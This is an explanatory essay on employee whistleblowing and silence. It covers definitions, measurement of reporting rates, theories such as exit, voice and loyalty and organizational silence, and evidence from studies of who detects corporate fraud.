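# Why Employees Report or Stay Silent about Organizational Wrongdoing

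## What counts as reporting wrongdoing, and what the rates measure

Employees are often the first to know about fraud or danger inside an organization, and many of them say nothing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced 216 alleged frauds at big US companies to their first exposure. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, more than the 10 percent exposed by auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's books. Exposing wrongdoing in this way is usually called whistleblowing. The term came into use in the early 1970s, according to *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017), and researchers on organizations took it up in the following decade. Lawmakers have a practical interest in whistleblowing. The European Union's directive on whistleblowers opens with the observation that people who work for or with an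 organization are often the first to learn of a threat to the public.

Part of the puzzle arises because researchers usually count silence per person, while Dyck and colleagues counted exposure per fraud. Fifty people may know about one fraud, and one of them can expose it even if the rest stay silent.

### The definition and its neighbours

Most researchers use a definition from *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), by the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli. The paper defines whistleblowing as disclosure, by an organization's current or former members, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to someone who "may be able to effect action".

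The word "members" excludes journalists, customers and rival firms, but includes people who have already left the organization. Near and Miceli add that whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, so a plant manager who finds a disconnected alarm and orders staff to reconnect it is not blowing the whistle. In this field, "wrongdoing" means conduct that a member of the organization perceives as illegal, unethical or dangerous. The definition requires no proof, so a person who is sincerely mistaken can still be a whistleblower. The recipient must be able to do something about the wrongdoing, so telling a spouse, or a colleague over lunch, normally does not count.

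Scholars disagree most about whether the recipient must be an outsider. De Peuter and Storms (2021), in *Whistleblowing in Science*, set Near and Miceli's definition beside a stricter one that Jubb proposed in 1999. Jubb's whistleblowers go to an outside body without being obliged to, and their disclosure enters the public record. This definition has some merit, because going public usually means breaking a confidence and is a much bigger step than sending a memo to the compliance office (the department that checks whether a company follows the rules). De Peuter and Storms nevertheless find it too strict, and Near and Miceli had already given a good reason to keep the definition wide, which is that researchers have to study both inside and outside reports to find out how they differ. The wide definition does little harm if researchers count internal reports, which go to a manager, hotline,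 compliance office or board, separately from external disclosures, which go to a regulator, court, journalist or the public.

Jubb's condition about obligation complicates the measurement of rates more. Internal auditors report misconduct as part of their job. Near and Miceli count them as whistleblowers, but Brown, Mazurski and Olsen (2008), in *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, call such cases "role reports" and subtract them when estimating how many public servants blow the whistle. Researchers could therefore publish quite different rates from the same survey answers.

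Whistleblowing overlaps with several other behaviours that appear in the same studies, the broadest of which is employee voice. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines voice as voluntarily passing suggestions, concerns, opinions or news of problems to someone higher up in the organization, and silence as withholding them. A nurse who proposes a better shift rota is using voice. If she tells the ward manager that a colleague falsifies drug charts, that is both voice and whistleblowing. Reporting the charts to the health regulator is whistleblowing but not voice, because the regulator is outside the organization. An employee who noticed no problem does not count as silent, because they had nothing to withhold.

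Leaks can overlap with whistleblowing, but they need not reveal wrongdoing. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, which is about the US government, the legal scholar David Pozen (2013) starts by describing leaks as anonymous disclosures of confidential information to the press. He argues that superiors at least half-approve of a good deal of leaking, which makes such leaking close to the opposite of dissent. An employee who secretly gives a reporter proof of a faked safety test has both leaked and blown the whistle, while an official who passes on gossip about a cabinet quarrel has only leaked.

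A complaint about one's own treatment, such as a missed promotion, is a grievance. Brown and colleagues exclude grievances from their estimate of public interest whistleblowing, but they admit that the line is hard to draw. An unfair promotion may be a symptom of wider corruption. An employee may know about a fraud for years but mention it only after falling out with a manager. Another may raise a concern first and then have a grievance because the manager reacted badly. A case handler who files all of these under "personal dispute" will miss some real reports of wrongdoing.

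Resigning does not by itself count as whistleblowing, because it informs nobody of the wrongdoing. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "exit", leaving an organization, from "voice", trying to change it, and Near and Miceli classify whistleblowing as voice. An accountant who quits in disgust and keeps quiet has reported nothing, and the organization has one fewer witness. If the same accountant writes to the regulator a month later, that does count, because the definition includes former members.

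### From an event to public knowledge

Near and Miceli treated whistleblowing as a process of four decisions in a fixed order. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organization decides whether to stop the activity, and then whether to punish the person who reported it. The cycle may start again with a new recipient, often outside the organization. Vandekerckhove and Phillips build on this by studying whistleblowing as a series of attempts, in which the response to one attempt shapes the next.

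An engineer who notices that two test reports for the same part disagree must decide whether the discrepancy is a typing error or fraud. If the engineer concludes that someone altered the figures and tells a manager, the manager may look into it or do nothing. If nothing happens, the engineer can drop the matter, try someone more senior, or go to a regulator, who must find the report credible enough to open an inquiry. Opening an inquiry does not inform the public. EU law treats public disclosure as a separate form of reporting with its own conditions, as eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published* explains.

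The process can also end early, when the manager investigates and the company corrects the test results. Nobody outside the company hears of it, and colleagues may not either. De Peuter and Storms point out that institutions sometimes keep sanctions confidential, which can give the false impression that nothing happened.

For an employee who starts inside, the chance that an observation reaches the public through that employee is a product of conditional chances:

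P(public) = P(judges it wrong, having observed it) × P(reports inside, having judged it wrong) × P(gets no adequate response, having reported) × P(goes outside, having got none) × P(outsiders believe it and make it public, having heard it)

The rate at which people go straight to a regulator, without reporting internally first, has to be calculated as a second product with fewer factors. Researchers normally measure one factor, or a few multiplied together, and the denominator of each factor is the group of people who reached that step.

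### An invented company of 1,000 employees

The figures below are made up. They cover the staff of one company over one year. For simplicity, everyone who reports wrongdoing outside the company has first reported it inside.

| Step | People | Share of the previous step | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at the company | 1,000 | – | 100% |
| Observe a questionable practice | 200 | 20% | 20% |
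| Judge it wrong | 160 | 80% | 16% |
| Report it inside | 96 | 60% | 9.6% |
| Get no adequate response | 36 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Go to a regulator or journalist | 3 | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| Convince the outsider, who makes it public | 1 | 33.3% | 0.1% |

The reporting rate is the share of employees who say they reported wrongdoing, among those who say they observed it. For example, if a survey includes 200 eyewitnesses, 160 might say they observed wrongdoing, while the other 40 don't consider what they saw to be wrongdoing. If 96 of the 160 say they reported it, the reporting rate is 60 percent.

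In the same company, in the same year, 3 of the 160 (under 2 percent) told anyone outside. Sixty of the people who reported got an adequate response and had no reason to go further, while 33 got none and gave up. External disclosure is rare here partly because internal reporting works and partly because people stop trying when it fails. Readers can't tell from the 2 percent figure alone how much each reason contributes.

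The rate depends on the denominator, even within a single step. The same 96 people are 60 percent of those who judged something wrong, 48 percent of the eyewitnesses and 9.6 percent of the staff. The wording of the questionnaire also changes these numbers. Brown and colleagues gave public servants a list of 38 kinds of wrongdoing, while an earlier Australian survey gave five examples, and a longer list will remind more people of something they saw.

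Not all of the 64 people who did not report are a cause for concern. Suppose 24 of them had dealt with the matter themselves or knew that a colleague had already reported it. The other 40, or 25 percent of the 160, did nothing and knew of nobody else who had acted. Brown and colleagues call this percentage the inaction rate, and compute it only for wrongdoing that the respondent considered very or extremely serious. They prefer it to the reporting rate for comparing workplaces because a healthy organization may need only one report before it acts.

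These figures count people. Suppose the 160 people saw 40 separate matters, with four witnesses to each. The reporting rate is 60 percent whether the 96 reports cover all 40 matters or only 24, as they would if all four witnesses reported in those 24 cases and nobody did in the other 16.

A detection share is the share of discovered matters that a given group first brought to light. One hundred companies identical to this one would have 4,000 matters between them. If employees made 100 of these public, one per company, and auditors, regulators, journalists and others exposed another 400, the employees' detection share would be 100 out of 500, or 20 percent. The calculation would exclude the remaining 3,500 matters, even though managers may have quietly fixed many of them after an internal report.

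Comparing this 20 percent with the 60 percent reporting rate makes no sense, because the two can change independently. If auditors and other outsiders become careless and expose only 100 cases instead of 400, the employees' share rises to 50 percent even though employees behave as before. If every company begins to respond properly to internal reports and nobody goes outside, the employees' share of public cases falls to zero while the reporting rate stays at 60 percent. The share also depends heavily on where the researcher looks for discovered cases. The same employees would probably have a far larger share in the companies' own investigation files, because those files include matters that never became public.

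The same arithmetic partly explains the opening puzzle. If 50 employees know about one large fraud and each independently has a 2 percent chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent, even though on average 49 of the 50 keep quiet. An audit team that works as a unit and has a 30 percent chance of exposing the fraud would do so less often than this mostly silent workforce. But the calculation assumes that employees decide independently, and those who share a manager, a contract and a fear of dismissal may all stay silent for the same reason. If all 50 always made the same decision, the chance would fall from 64 percent to 2 percent. Real workforces presumably fall somewhere in between.

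### What each kind of evidence can show

Records of exposed frauds show who started the exposure, but they omit frauds that stayed hidden, and Dyck and colleagues concede that an employee may have secretly tipped off a journalist or auditor whom they credit. Surveys reach people who kept quiet, but they depend on memory and on each respondent's own idea of wrongdoing, and a survey of current staff, like that of Brown and colleagues, misses everyone who has left. Hotline records date each report but leave out anyone who never called. Court files, press coverage and advice-line notes let a researcher follow one case through several steps, though Vandekerckhove and Phillips warn that all three over-represent reports that went badly. In vignette studies, people read a short invented case and say what they would do. The researcher can vary the severity or the evidence and hold the rest fixed,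 but learns only about intentions. Experiments record what people actually do, usually with little at stake. Natural experiments estimate how a change the researchers did not control, such as a new law, affects real reports, though a rise in reports may still mean more wrongdoing, more willingness to report it, or both.

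## Theories of why employees speak, stay silent or leave

An employee who notices wrongdoing can speak up, keep quiet or leave. Most theories of that choice draw partly on Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The book is mostly about people whose supplier, or an organization they belong to, is getting worse. Hirschman wanted to know how the people in charge find out in time to fix the problems.

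### Exit, voice and loyalty

When customers leave, managers learn that something is wrong, but not much about what it is. They learn more from complaints. Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". He assumed that people generally lose nothing by leaving unless they feel loyal, whereas complaining takes time and effort and may achieve nothing.

On those assumptions, easy exit reduces voice, because few people will bother to complain if they can easily go elsewhere. Those who care most about quality also tend to leave first, and they would have made the best critics. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad although lorries competed with it for freight. The most demanding customers switched to lorries, and the lost business hardly affected the railway's managers because the state covered its losses.

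Hirschman describes loyalty as an attachment that makes people put off leaving. A loyal member who thinks the organization can recover will stay for a while and try to fix it, which gives voice time to work. Loyalty can also keep people in place too long. Hirschman discusses US officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government, hoping to do some good from the inside. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could safely discount them.

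The possibility of exit also helps voice. Managers can ignore a complaint from someone who has nowhere to go, but they have to take more notice of a valued employee who might resign. Easy exit makes people less willing to speak up but gives more force to those who do. Hirschman concluded that voice works best when leaving is possible but not too easy. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a political science article that looks back on his book after fifty years, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that leaders respond when members can leave easily and also when they cannot leave at all, since trapped members have reason to act together. Leaders respond less when leaving is possible but difficult, presumably because some of the people who would have organized the others have gone.

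Hirschman's theory fits fraud less well than it fits a declining product. It assumes that managers want the organization to recover and that they lose something when a critic leaves. A manager who is running a fraud may be delighted to see a worried accountant go. The accountant would then achieve little by threatening to resign and much more by threatening to tell the regulator.

### Neglect, and tests with employees

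Employees can also stay, say nothing and stop trying. In *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988) treated this as a fourth response, neglect, which covers lateness, lost interest and rising error rates. They classed neglect as passive and destructive, and voice as active and constructive. They also defined "loyalty" more passively than Hirschman did, as waiting and hoping for things to improve. "Constructive" refers only to the relationship with the employer, so an employee who waits patiently for a fraud to stop would count as constructive.

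Researchers expected good outside options to raise voice (speaking up) as well as exit (leaving), because an employee with somewhere to go risks less by annoying the boss. They first asked 128 students to imagine a supervisor who had begun to give arbitrary instructions. A good job offer raised the students' average voice score from 6.21 to 6.75 on a nine-point scale, and their exit score from 2.44 to 5.65. In a survey of 473 unionized employees at a communications company, good alternatives predicted voice better than either job satisfaction or investment in the job (seniority, training and other things people lose by leaving). Together, the three factors explained only about 8 percent of the variation in voice.

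In the last study, 80 students decoded reporters' notes in a mock newsroom while a supervisor's feedback got steadily worse. Half expected good pay if they switched to another task, and the other half expected poor pay. At the end, each student chose one of four memos to send to the supervisor.

| Memo | Well-paid alternative (40 students) | Poorly paid alternative (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Exit: asks to transfer | 16 | 8 |
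| Voice: proposes changes | 11 | 12 |
| Loyalty: is content to stay | 6 | 7 |
| Neglect: has lost enthusiasm | 7 | 13 |

On the questionnaires, students with a well-paid alternative had reported slightly stronger intentions to speak up. When students had to pick a single action, twice as many of those with a well-paid alternative asked to leave as those without one, and about the same number spoke up. The groups are too small to rule out a modest effect on speaking up, and real employees can complain first and leave later. The study also concerned bad supervision rather than wrongdoing, although Rusbult and colleagues cite an earlier study by Miceli and Near that linked good alternatives to whistleblowing.

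Intending to leave is different from having somewhere to go. In *Quitting before leaving*, Burris, Detert and Chiaburu (2008) measured detachment by asking employees whether they intended to leave, and attachment by their emotional commitment to the organization. Employees who intended to leave spoke up less to their superiors. Commitment did not predict voice, which fits poorly with Hirschman's view of loyalty. Intention to leave also helped to explain why employees with abusive bosses, or a poor relationship with their boss, were quieter. Such employees seem to have given up on the organization some time before they resign, while they can still see what goes on there.

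### Weighing a report

Near and Miceli, whose definition of whistleblowing most researchers use, analysed the decision with expectancy theory, which holds that people act when they expect the action to bring about something they value. A potential whistleblower has four questions to answer: whether the practice is wrong, whether it is their duty to act, whether a report would work, and what it would cost them. In a simplified form, someone who has judged the practice wrong reports it if

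p × B + D > C + q × R

- p is how much the employee thinks a report would raise the chance that the wrongdoing stops.
- B is how much the employee values stopping it, which normally grows with the harm.
- D is the pull of duty, or the value of having acted even if nothing changes.
- C is the certain cost of reporting, such as time, effort and awkwardness with colleagues.
- q is the employee's estimate of the chance of retaliation.
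- R is how much retaliation would hurt.

D may shrink when other people also know about the wrongdoing, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. D also includes the worth some people find in taking part for its own sake, which Hirschman later conceded he had overlooked by treating voice only as a burden.

Suppose that B and R are both 100, D is 2 and C is 3. An employee who thinks a report has a 10 percent chance (p) of working and a 20 percent risk of retaliation stays silent, because the left-hand side is 12 and the right-hand side is 23. If a new law cuts the perceived risk to 5 percent, the right-hand side drops to 8 and the employee reports. A company could get the same result without the law by acting visibly on earlier reports. If that raised p to 25 percent, the left-hand side would rise to 27, which is more than 23, and the employee would report.

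The weakness of this account is that it can fit any outcome after the fact. When someone reports despite ruinous consequences, researchers can always say that D must have been large. To test the account, they have to measure the terms separately, or vary one while holding the others constant. It also assumes that each employee weighs the terms alone, whereas several later theories start from the premise that employees do not.

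### Fear, resignation and unspoken rules

Morrison and Milliken's theory of organizational silence, from 2000, explains how a whole workforce can come to keep quiet about problems that everyone can see. Their *Sounds of Silence* compares this to the story of the emperor's new clothes, because employees discuss the problems in private but only the foolish or naive mention them in public. The silence begins with managers who dislike bad news and who believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is healthy. Such managers keep decision-making to themselves, set up few channels for criticism and dismiss the criticism they do get. Employees talk to one another and come to share the belief that speaking up is both pointless and dangerous. The managers then hear no objections and conclude that everyone agrees with them.

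These beliefs correspond to a low p and a high q in the inequality. Everyone holds them at once, which is one reason fifty witnesses to a fraud may behave more like a single witness.

The two beliefs also lead to different kinds of silence. In 2001 the management scholars Pinder and Harlos distinguished fearful silence, in which people know what they would say if it were safe, from resigned silence, in which they no longer expect anything to change. With the numbers above, a resigned employee for whom p is zero compares a duty of 2 with a cost of 3 and stays silent even if nobody would retaliate, so legal protection doesn't change the decision. A fearful employee may stay silent despite proof that management acts on reports, if management also finds out who made them.

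Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, asked 40 full-time employees what they had kept from their superiors and why. The interviewees were part-time MBA students who worked in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. According to a summary by Psych Safety, a website on speaking up at work, 34 of the 40 could recall an important issue they had not felt able to raise, and roughly half were usually comfortable speaking up. They most often withheld concerns about a colleague's or supervisor's competence or performance (37.5 percent).

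Their most common reason for staying silent was fear that others would see them as negative, and that this would damage relationships they valued. The third most common was a belief that speaking up would be futile. In an excerpt that NYU Stern reprinted, one employee said that a comment "was unlikely to change anything". So both kinds of silence occurred, and the fear was largely social. Laws against dismissal do not stop colleagues from leaving someone out of lunch. The figure of 34 out of 40 is of little use for understanding silence about fraud, however, because the sample is small and privileged, the question covers a whole career, and "an important issue" could be a clumsy workflow.

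Feeling powerless also seems to make employees more likely to stay silent. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* reports that Morrison, See and Pan found this in a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. The effect was much weaker among employees who thought their supervisor was open to input.

An open supervisor may still hear very little. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate that people hold without examining them. In interviews at a large corporation, they found that such beliefs held employees back even from suggestions that would plainly help the company. They identified five rules:

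- The boss probably feels personally attached to whatever one is about to criticize.
- One needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem.
- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms one's career.

These beliefs helped to explain silence beyond what other known causes could. Some of the rules are reasonable in ordinary work but harmful when something is seriously wrong. The rule that employees need solid data before speaking up can silence an engineer who sees an early sign of danger, because engineers rarely have such data at that stage. The rule against going over the boss's head protects a boss who is falsifying records. Because people apply these rules without thinking, an employee may never weigh the costs and benefits of speaking up. A new manager who sincerely invites criticism should therefore expect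 a slow response, whereas on the cost-benefit account employees should speak up as soon as they believe the invitation.

In a 1999 study of work teams, Amy Edmondson defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is a safe place to take risks with other people, such as admitting a mistake or asking a naive question. Safety here means safety from humiliation as well as punishment. Because the belief is about the team, it may not extend to the rest of the organization. A nurse may feel safe with the ward team and still fear the hospital's lawyers. High scores on a team survey are therefore weak evidence that anyone would report the hospital's management.

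### Speaking up about some things and not others

How much employees speak up is only weakly related to how much they hold back. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of −0.15 between voice and silence, so differences in one account for about 2 percent of the variation in the other. This suggests that silence is not just the absence of voice, and that what increases one does not necessarily reduce the other.

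An employee either speaks or stays silent on any single issue, but when researchers add up many issues over time, how much employees say does not reliably show how much they withhold. One person may send in ideas every week yet keep quiet about a fraud, while another has little to say and holds nothing back. A company that counts suggestions, or even minor safety reports, could easily misjudge what its staff are withholding.

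Sherf and colleagues trace the difference between voice and silence to two systems of motivation, one for pursuing rewards and one for avoiding threats. They expected voice to depend more on perceived impact (the belief that speaking up changes things) and silence to depend more on psychological safety. Psych Safety reports the effect sizes from their 162 papers. Of the part of the variation in voice that the two factors explained, perceived impact accounted for 67 percent and psychological safety for 28 percent. Of the explained variation in silence, impact accounted for 11 percent and safety for 85 percent. The voice data came from over 50,000 people and the silence data from roughly 12,500. A six-month panel study found the same pattern from month to month. It found no sign that speaking up or staying silent changed people's later sense of impact or safety.

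This fits the interviews, in which fear of a bad label ranked above futility. If it carries over to wrongdoing, a company that visibly acts on suggestions will get more suggestions but may not hear about fraud. Anonymous channels or protection from punishment would then do more to get fraud reported. But most of the pooled research concerns everyday ideas and problems. Someone deciding whether to report a crime faces one large issue, where speaking and silence are opposites, so both impact and safety could matter a good deal.

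### Outside jobs and quiet departures

The theories disagree most clearly about employees who could easily find work elsewhere. In the inequality, a good outside offer lowers R because it makes dismissal less painful. If R falls from 100 to 30, the employee in the earlier example compares 12 with 9 and reports. Hirschman's argument adds the option of leaving without reporting. Reporting is better than staying silent by 3, but if taking the other job is better than staying silent by 5, the employee leaves and doesn't report.

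Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the person still wants to stay. Rusbult and colleagues found in all three studies that investment in the job increased voice most among satisfied employees, although in the survey the difference was too small to be reliable. If so, the employee most likely to report internally would have good prospects elsewhere, have spent many years in the job and generally like it. A newcomer with equally good prospects and no attachment would be more likely to just leave. A study that combines these two groups could find that outside job prospects make no difference to reporting, even if they strongly affect what both groups do.

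When worried employees leave quietly, the wrongdoing can become much less likely to be reported. Suppose ten employees know about a falsified safety test. Three are worried, and each has a 20 percent chance of reporting it within a year, while the other seven each have a 1 percent chance. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is about 52 percent. If the three leave without reporting it, the chance falls to about 7 percent. A survey of the remaining staff would find witnesses far less willing to report, on average, than before, even though no individual had become less willing.

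The people who left still know about the test, and as former members they can still blow the whistle. Their old employer can no longer dismiss them, but they may have signed a secrecy agreement, and they cannot go back for another document when a regulator asks for one. Hirschman explained why some would speak anyway. A customer who stops buying a bad product is rid of it, but an engineer who quits over an unsafe dam may still live downstream. He argued that someone in that position is really choosing between fighting from inside and fighting from outside. One way to start fighting from outside is to resign publicly and give reasons, as some employees of AI companies have done.

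## Records of known frauds and who detected them

To learn how often a fraud is exposed by an employee, researchers have to start with frauds that became public and find out who exposed them. Dyck and colleagues did this for frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004.

### From 2,171 lawsuits to 216 frauds

When a US company's share price drops on bad news, law firms routinely and quickly look for grounds to sue it on behalf of shareholders, so a serious fraud at a large company is unlikely to emerge without such a suit, called a securities class action. Dyck and colleagues therefore began with the 2,171 class actions that a Stanford database listed for the period.

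Many class actions have little merit, so the researchers excluded most of them. They kept suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and suits over certain practices of banks, funds and analysts, which left 230. Finally, they removed 14 companies that could not have known, when they made optimistic statements, that things would turn out badly.

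The remaining 216 are alleged frauds. All settled before a verdict, nearly always without an admission, partly because directors' insurance does not pay out if a court finds fraud. Some may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes.

### Finding the first detector

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find who set off the chain of events that exposed the fraud. A law student and at least one of the three authors coded each case separately, and a year later the authors coded every case again without looking at the earlier answers.

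The person the press calls the whistleblower sometimes came forward too late to be counted as the one who exposed the fraud. Sherron Watkins, an executive at the energy company Enron, became famous as its whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* because the scandal was already becoming public when her information appeared. This is a reasonable way to identify who starts an exposure, but it gives no credit to an employee whose documents prove what a reporter already suspected. Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2014), in *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, describe financial misconduct as reaching investors through a complex sequence of events, and choosing one of those events always takes some judgment.

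Share prices fell by an average of 20 percent in the two days around the article that the researchers treated as exposing each fraud. Investors were evidently learning something new, which is good evidence for the dates the researchers chose.

The company's own management or board revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, mostly after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The usual percentages, including the 17 percent for employees, cover only the other 152. Employees exposed 12 percent of all 216 frauds.

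| First to expose the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
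| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger settlements and fines. Dyck and colleagues capped the weights of the largest tenth of cases because Enron ($7.4 billion) and the services company Cendant ($9.7 billion) would otherwise have dominated the results. Weighting by size raises the media's share from 13 to almost 24 percent but hardly changes the employees' share. Journalists have more to gain from exposing a huge fraud at a famous company than a technical breach at an obscure one.

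The count for short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, is the least certain. The researchers found explicit evidence of their role in only five cases. They credited short sellers with 17 more because an unusual number of investors had bet against the company in the three months before the fraud was exposed. Such bets may show that short sellers suspected a fraud, but not that they exposed it.

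"Employee" here includes an engineer and a trainee, but also a finance chief, trade unions, and a new chief executive who forced his company to disclose its problems and then left. Some of these people had far more power than the typical witness.

With only 26 employee cases, chance alone could have put the employees' share between about 12 and 24 percent, so their lead over short sellers and analysts may mean nothing. The figures also depend on the sample and the coding. A 2007 version of the paper by Dyck and colleagues put the employees' share at 19 percent and that of industry regulators at 16 percent. The ranking may also differ in other countries. Sun, Sun and Wu (2021), in *Who detects corporate fraud under the thriving of the new media?*, found that the media were the most important outside force in exposing fraud at Chinese listed companies from 2006 to 2015.

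### Rewards and costs

Employees learn about fraud through their ordinary work, whereas a short seller or a lawyer has to look for it. According to Dyck and colleagues, detectors without ready access to inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a given fraud. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they weighted cases by size, perhaps because exposing a huge fraud is worth the effort even for an outsider.

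Money also seems to matter. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the government can bring a qui tam suit and collect 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Such suits are much more likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 health-care frauds (41 percent), compared with 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14 percent). A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, although 17 cases are too few to estimate its size precisely.

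The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues allowed for two other explanations: employees might speak up more in any heavily regulated industry, and health-care companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more people see what the executives do. Rewards also did not seem to encourage baseless accusations, since the researchers had discarded 13 of 30 health-care suits (43%) as weak, compared with 272 of 471 (58%) in other industries.

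They could not rule out that health-care fraud is easier for ordinary staff to notice. A billing clerk can see that a hospital has charged the government for treatment nobody received, while perhaps only a few people in finance can see an inflated valuation at an energy company. The reward also cannot explain every health-care case, because the vice president who exposed HealthSouth, a hospital company, filed no suit. Studies of changes in reward laws can better separate the effect of money from the effect of the type of fraud.

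The three qui tam suits that settled paid the whistleblowers $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waits of five to ten years. Most employees had no prospect of such a payment. In about a third of the named cases, employees seem to have come forward instead to avoid legal liability for a fraud they were close to.

The whistleblower's name was public in 17 employee cases. In 14 of these (82 percent), the whistleblower alleged that they were dismissed, forced to leave or given significantly different duties. One former executive moved to five towns over the next ten years. An engineer at a utility company, whose co-workers had shunned him, told a reporter he would not blow the whistle again.

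The 82 percent includes departures that had other causes, so it is not a retaliation rate, though it is sometimes read as one. The HealthSouth vice president was sentenced to 27 months for his part in the fraud, and the chief executive who forced his company's disclosure resigned. One executive appears in more than one of the 17 cases. The figure also leaves out ten cases in which the whistleblowers stayed unnamed. If none of them suffered, the share would drop to 14 of 27, or about half. Dyck and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. People who came forward presumably expected it to be worth the risk, so those who stayed silent may have had even more to lose. Surveys are a better guide to how often retaliation happens, because they also reach people whose reports never made the news.

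Journalists fared better after exposing fraud. The researchers compared 17 such journalists with colleagues in similar jobs. After a year, 18 percent of the journalists who had exposed fraud had moved to a better job and none to a worse one, while 10 percent of their colleagues had moved to a better job and 12 percent to a worse one. Auditors fared worse. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 15 percent when another outsider exposed it.

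In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees of listed companies new protection from dismissal for reporting fraud. The share of frauds exposed by employees then fell from 18 percent (21 of 114) to 13 percent (5 of 38), and Dyck and colleagues see no sign that the protection helped. But the same law also put pressure on auditors, whose share rose from 6 to 24 percent. If auditors are excluded from both periods, the employees' share fell only from 20 to 17 percent. Employees could have been as willing to report fraud as before, and five cases are too few to judge the law's effect.

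### Theft from the employer

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, studies a very different set of cases. For its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), investigators each described the largest fraud they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025, which gave 2,402 usable cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips led to the discovery of 43 percent of the frauds, compared with 15 percent for internal audit and 13 percent for management review. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips.

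Multiplying the two figures (0.43 × 0.55) gives the share of all cases that began with an employee's tip, about 24 percent. The true share could be a little higher, because 14 percent of tips were anonymous and some of those must have come from employees. If all of them did, the share would be about 30 percent.

The ACFE's 24 percent is better compared with Dyck and colleagues' 12 percent, which is a share of all 216 frauds and half the ACFE figure. Their 17 percent excludes all frauds that management or the board revealed, whereas the ACFE includes frauds that the company's own managers and auditors discovered.

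One likely reason for the difference is who the victim was. The ACFE studies fraud against the employer. Ninety percent of its cases involved the theft or misuse of the organization's assets, only 6 percent involved false financial statements, and the median loss was $104,000. A warehouse worker who reports a colleague for stealing stock is helping the company and can tell the supervisor. An accountant who discovers that the chief executive has inflated the company's revenue may have nobody inside to tell, and exposing the fraud will hurt the company and possibly everyone who works there.

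The two samples also selected cases differently. The ACFE included a case only if the investigation was complete and the investigator was reasonably sure who the culprit was, but the case didn't have to be public. The other study included only frauds that became public, led to a lawsuit and cost the company millions of dollars. The median bill for settlements and fines was $34 million. The ACFE's selection method may overstate the role of tips, since companies often call in an investigator because somebody has complained. A manager who catches a dishonest cashier and fires them the same day might never involve an investigator.

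The ACFE figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how companies learn about theft by their staff. The class-action cases, though old, are a better guide to who detects wrongdoing that benefits the organization itself.

### How many frauds does anyone detect?

Both samples contain only frauds that somebody found. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave researchers a way to try to estimate how many go undetected. Andersen was Enron's auditor, and in 2001 it audited about a fifth of all large listed US companies. When Enron's accounts turned out to be false late that year, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the books carefully, and journalists and short sellers were looking for similar frauds.

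Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated this as a natural experiment. Their sample was 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies. They looked at frauds that came to light between the end of November 2001 and the end of 2003 but had begun before that period, so the new scrutiny could not have deterred them.

Suppose that a share f of companies in both groups was committing fraud, and that the normal chance of detection is d. Among the other companies, the share caught is f × d. If the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, the share caught there is f. Dividing the first share by the second cancels f and leaves d:

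d = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

The researchers calculated this for four measures of misconduct. The counts in the table follow from the totals and ratios that they report.

| Measure | Former Andersen clients caught | Other companies caught | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors detected | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Accounts restated for more than a clerical error | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
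| Fraud alleged in class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

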